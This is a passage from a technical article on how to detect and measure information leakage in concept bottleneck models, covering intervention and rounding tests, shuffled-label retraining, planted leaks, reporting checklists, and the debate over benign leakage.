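The OIS and NIS can miss a leak because nobody has labelled the leaked information, because the predictors cannot extract it, or because it only matters when the image changes. The table lists checks that cover these gaps.

| What the scores can miss | Check | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the task label | CTL; comparison with a label predictor trained on the true concepts | None for the CTL, one label predictor for the comparison |
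| Whether the label predictor uses hidden information | Correcting the concepts; rounding the model's own values | None |
| Leakage that a training method permits | Retraining on shuffled concept labels | One full model |
| Use of the wrong part of the image | Covering or editing parts of the image | None |
| Leaks too fine for the predictors | A planted leak of known size | One more set of predictors |

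### Correcting and rounding the concepts

To plot an intervention curve, the evaluator replaces each test image's predicted concepts with their true values, one at a time, and records the task accuracy after each step. Mutually exclusive concepts, such as the possible wing colours, have to change together. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports curves for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 143 concepts. After 50 corrections in random order, a hard CBM's accuracy had risen from 86.8% to 89.3%, while a label-free CBM's had fallen from 86.7% to 77.8%. Label-free CBMs need no human concept labels because they take their concept values from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

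A falling curve is not certain evidence of leakage, although Parisini and colleagues treat it as such. They also hold that a rising curve does not prove leakage is absent. In the CIFAR experiments, accuracy dipped after the first few corrections for a stochastic CBM, which models the dependence between concepts with a normal distribution. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes the dip to the way this model updates the other concepts after a correction. The order of corrections also affects the curve, so a report should state it. For one stochastic CBM on the bird data, the average accuracy along the curve was 98.0% when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first and 93.6% when the order was random.

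A shorter version compares only the two ends of the curve: accuracy with the model's own concepts and accuracy with every true concept revealed. Revealing all the concepts raised the accuracy of the hard and stochastic CBMs and sharply lowered that of the label-free CBM. This comparison can miss leakage because it adds two effects together. If correcting mistakes raises accuracy by ten points and destroying hidden information lowers it by eight, the comparison shows only a two-point gain.

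To separate the two effects, the evaluator rounds each concept to the model's own answer, 0 or 1, and measures task accuracy again. Rounding changes none of the concept answers, so any loss in accuracy comes from removing the finer detail in the values. *Measuring What Matters* used this control on artificial images of robots. With concepts that CLIP had labelled, setting a label-free CBM's uncertain concepts to the dataset's labels lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Setting them to the model's own answers lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the corrections themselves did not cause the drop.

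Rounding can remove legitimate information along with leakage. A value of 0.6, for example, reflects the encoder's uncertainty about the wing, which the label predictor can legitimately use. Rounding also has little effect on a CEM whose probabilities are already close to 0 or 1, because the vectors barely change and keep any leakage they had.

### Retraining on shuffled concept labels

This test shows whether a type of model can solve the task when its concept labels are meaningless. The evaluator shuffles the concept labels among the training images, keeping each image's set of labels together, and does the same with the validation images. This preserves the correlations between concepts, but the labels no longer describe the images. The evaluator then retrains the model with the same settings. If its predictions depend only on what the concepts mean, its task accuracy should fall to chance.

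On CIFAR-100, where chance accuracy is 1%, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that, without correct concept labels, a hard CBM reached 1.0% accuracy, a stochastic CBM 5.0% and a label-free CBM 65.3%. The label-free CBM reached 64.8% with correct labels, so the meaning of its concepts did not measurably improve its accuracy.

The test's weakness is that it examines a different model from the one in use. Training a soft CBM jointly on shuffled concept labels pushes it to encode the class in its concept values, since nothing else can lower the task loss. The same architecture may leak much less when its concepts are useful. A high result therefore shows that the training method allows leakage, but gives little indication of how much a particular model leaks. The test can also miss leakage between concepts. The hard encoder that predicted an object's size from its roundness would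 pass, because roundness would not predict the shuffled size labels.

### Measuring information about the label

The evaluator can check for excess information about the task label by computing the CTL from the stored values, the concept labels and the task labels. In *CBM-Bench*, hard CBMs had almost no leakage by this measure on three image datasets, while soft CBMs consistently had more.

For vectors, the evaluator cannot subtract the true concept's value because of the estimation bias that Parisini and colleagues describe, and so can only compare models whose vectors have the same length. The CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it misses label information that several units carry only in combination.

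When the concept set is incomplete, a simpler check is to train a label predictor on the true concepts and compare its accuracy with the model's. PartImageNet, one of the datasets in *CBM-Bench*, has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a predictor trained on the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. The hard CBMs reached 9% to 10%, but a soft CBM reached 71% and a CEM 75%. These two models must get most of their accuracy from information that the true concepts don't contain. The comparison is useless when the concept set is complete, as in the bird data, because the true concepts alone allow perfect accuracy.

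A measure is also a weaker check on a model that was trained to optimise it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) adds a version of the CTL to the training loss of a CBM that reads both images and text. For such a model, a low CTL partly shows that the optimisation worked. Rounding and intervention tests are better evidence, because they don't use the quantity that training minimised.

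### Testing which part of the image matters

The basic locality test is to cover parts of the image, as in the earlier bird example. But a black patch is itself unusual and may disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the part it hides.

*CBM-Bench* avoids such tests because of these artefacts and uses two alternatives. The first is SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another. Six supervised models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases, below chance. This is consistent with the models having memorised each species' usual attributes, although the synthetic images may have caused some of the errors.

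The other alternative, the energy pointing game, uses an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a concept prediction. The score is the share of positive attribution inside the annotated region. For an ordinary CBM on the bird data, the score was 0.28 with one attribution method and 0.65 with another. Scores can be compared between models only if they come from the same attribution method, and the absolute value means little.

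### What recent evaluations use

There is no standard set of measures yet. *CBM-Bench* (November 2026) combines the CTL with a new purity score. Moreau and colleagues report the CTL and ICL. *Measuring What Matters* (June 2026) tests for leakage by intervening with each model's own rounded answers. Galliamov and colleagues still use the OIS and NIS, and *Certified, Not Explained* reports the OIS with its diagonal and off-diagonal parts.

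*CBM-Bench* bases its purity score on the variation of information, the uncertainty that remains about each of two variables once the other is known. The benchmark converts this distance into an agreement score between each true concept and each predicted one. Purity is the gap between the best and second-best agreement, averaged over the concepts. The score has no oracle baseline, so correlated concepts lower it even in a perfect model. If two concepts always have the same label, the gap for both is zero.

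The benchmark also adds three results into one "intervention risk":

$$\text{CTL} + (1 - \text{EPG}) + (1 - \text{purity}),$$

where EPG is the score from the energy pointing game. Changing the attribution method for the ordinary CBM above would lower its risk by 0.37 without changing the model. The separate values are more useful than the sum.

### Planting a leak of known size

A low OIS is convincing only if the same procedure would have found a leak. The evaluator can test this with artificial representations built from the true labels:

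1. Choose two concepts, such as "red" and "large". Give red objects a value of 0.97 or 0.99 and other objects 0.01 or 0.03.
2. Use the higher value of each pair for large objects and the lower one for the rest, but swap them at random in a share $1-a$ of the images.
3. Represent every other concept by its true label plus a little random noise, and run the usual procedure.
4. Divide the measured gap for "red" and "large" by the gap that an ideal predictor would find.

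If the concepts are independent, the ideal gap is $a - 0.5$. With five concepts and $a = 0.75$, the planted leak should produce an OIS of 0.10 and raise the NIS by about 0.05. If the concepts are correlated, the artificial unit still has only four values. The evaluator can compute the ideal AUC by counting how often "large" is true for each value, then subtract the oracle entry to get the ideal gap.

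The entries without a planted leak are a control, because their gaps show how large an error can arise by chance alone. Repeating the test with $a = 0.6$ and $a = 0.9$, and with closer or wider spacing, shows which leaks the predictors can find. For a CEM, the artificial vectors can hold the label in one coordinate, the mark in another and noise in the rest.

As with the hand-made impure code from 2023, the recovered share applies only to leaks with a similar code and is not a correction factor for real models.

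### What a report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to tell leakage from concept errors and noise:

- **The matrices:** the purity matrix, the oracle matrix and their difference, with the number of positive test examples for each concept.
- **The parts of the OIS:** the mean diagonal AUC, and separate totals for the squared off-diagonal gaps above and below the oracle.
- **Both NIS values:** the model's score and the oracle NIS, with the niches, the thresholds and whether each niche had a newly trained classifier.
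- **The inputs:** whether the predictors received probabilities, logits, vectors or rounded values, and whether the label predictor receives the same.
- **The predictors:** their architecture, training length, input scaling and data split.
- **The repeats:** one interval for repeated evaluations of the same model and another for models from separate training runs.
- **The controls:** the largest gap without a leak, and the share of the planted leak that the predictors recovered.

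Repeating the evaluation gives an interval for how precisely the procedure measures one model. The interval from retraining helps show whether a difference in scores comes from the method or from chance variation between training runs.

Parisini and colleagues propose a rule for comparing two models with the CTL and ICL. Under this rule, one model leaks more if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other does not clearly differ. If the scores clearly disagree, the comparison is inconclusive. The same caution makes sense for the longer list of checks here.

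### A verdict on two models with the same OIS

Suppose two soft CBMs describe objects with five independent concepts, including "large", "round" and "red". The values below are invented and represent averages over enough repeats to make the noise small.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Mean diagonal AUC | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Largest off-diagonal gaps | +0.01, −0.01 | +0.22, +0.19 |
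| NIS minus oracle NIS | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| CTL | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Task accuracy with the model's own values | 80% | 95% |
| Task accuracy after rounding those values | 79% | 84% |
| Task accuracy with all true concepts | 94% | 84% |
| Accuracy of a predictor trained on the true concepts | 95% | 95% |

In the control run, the largest gap without a leak was 0.03, and the predictors measured a planted gap of 0.20 as 0.16.

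Model A's OIS comes almost entirely from its diagonal. It predicts its own concepts poorly, and correcting them raises task accuracy by 14 points. Rounding the concept values lowers accuracy by only one point, so the label predictor makes little use of their fine detail. This model needs a better encoder or better concept labels, not a leakage penalty.

Model B predicts its concepts well, but its "red" and "round" units reveal size far more than the true labels do. Both gaps are several times larger than any in the clean control. Rounding alone causes an 11-point drop, so the label predictor also relies on hidden detail. Providing the true concepts does not recover those points, and the intervention score is 0.11. A user should test corrections to "red" and "round" separately before making either in this model.

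The evaluator can conclude that model B has a leak that affects its predictions. These checks found no leak in model A, but it could still have one. The predictors recovered 80% of the planted gap, so noise could hide a similar leak with a true gap below about 0.04. Neither model has had a locality test.

### How much leakage to accept

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal when the concept set is incomplete. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list every concept that a future task will need. On the reduced bird data, the model without leakage lost about 26 points of task accuracy, and its explanations were also incomplete because they could not include the missing concepts. A leaky model that still responds to corrections would then be the better choice.

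The proposal is to allow "benign" leakage. It divides each representation $\hat{C}_i$ into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that changes when a user corrects the concept and a remainder $R_i$. Leakage is benign if

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. By the first condition, the remainders supply what the image reveals about the label beyond the true concepts. By the second, the part that a user can correct adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

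To encourage models to respond to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss computed with all concepts set to their true values. Several leaky models that had barely responded to corrections then responded well. For a CEM, the extra loss lengthened training by only 10%. Even a network trained without a concept loss came to respond to corrections, and the neurons that users would correct predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81.

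For medicine and other high-risk uses, Parisini and colleagues instead advise against using a concept-based model if the true concepts cannot support an accurate prediction for the task and no further concepts are available. A clinician who corrects a tumour grade needs to know that the recommendation changed because of the grade, and higher average accuracy after corrections doesn't guarantee that.

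They also show how training with interventions can make a model respond misleadingly well to corrections. A CEM can put more information about the task into the vector for the correct concept state than into the vector for the wrong one. A correction then selects the more informative vector, and accuracy rises for a reason unrelated to the concept's meaning. They call this effect alignment leakage and found it on TabularToy and the bird data, but not on the other three datasets they tested. The effect weakens the case for benign leakage, because that case relies heavily on how well models respond to corrections.

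Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely harm interventions when the data change after training and can help a model learn shortcuts. The paper treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to refute the safety concerns. The main objection therefore still applies for a user who needs each correction to be safe.

The two sides disagree less about the kind of leakage that the OIS measures. If other units contain a complete copy of concept $i$, correcting the concept's own unit adds no information about the label, which violates the second condition for benign leakage whenever the concept matters. The argument from incomplete concepts justifies passing on *missing* information, but not duplicating a concept that already has a unit. In practice, it is hard to pass on missing information without also duplicating concepts. All birds of a species have the same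 attribute labels, so missing information that identifies the species also reveals every attribute.

A suitable target depends on what corrections are for. If every correction must be safe, the positive off-diagonal gaps should be no larger than those in the clean control, the CTL should be close to zero, and the label predictor should receive rounded values from an independently trained encoder. Meeting these conditions may greatly reduce accuracy. If users mainly want accurate predictions and corrections that help on average, a higher CTL is acceptable, but large gaps for the concepts they expect to correct are still a warning sign. Such a model also needs intervention tests on data that differ from its training set. No fixed OIS threshold works for either use, because a clean model's score depends on the number of concepts, their accuracy and the size of the test set.
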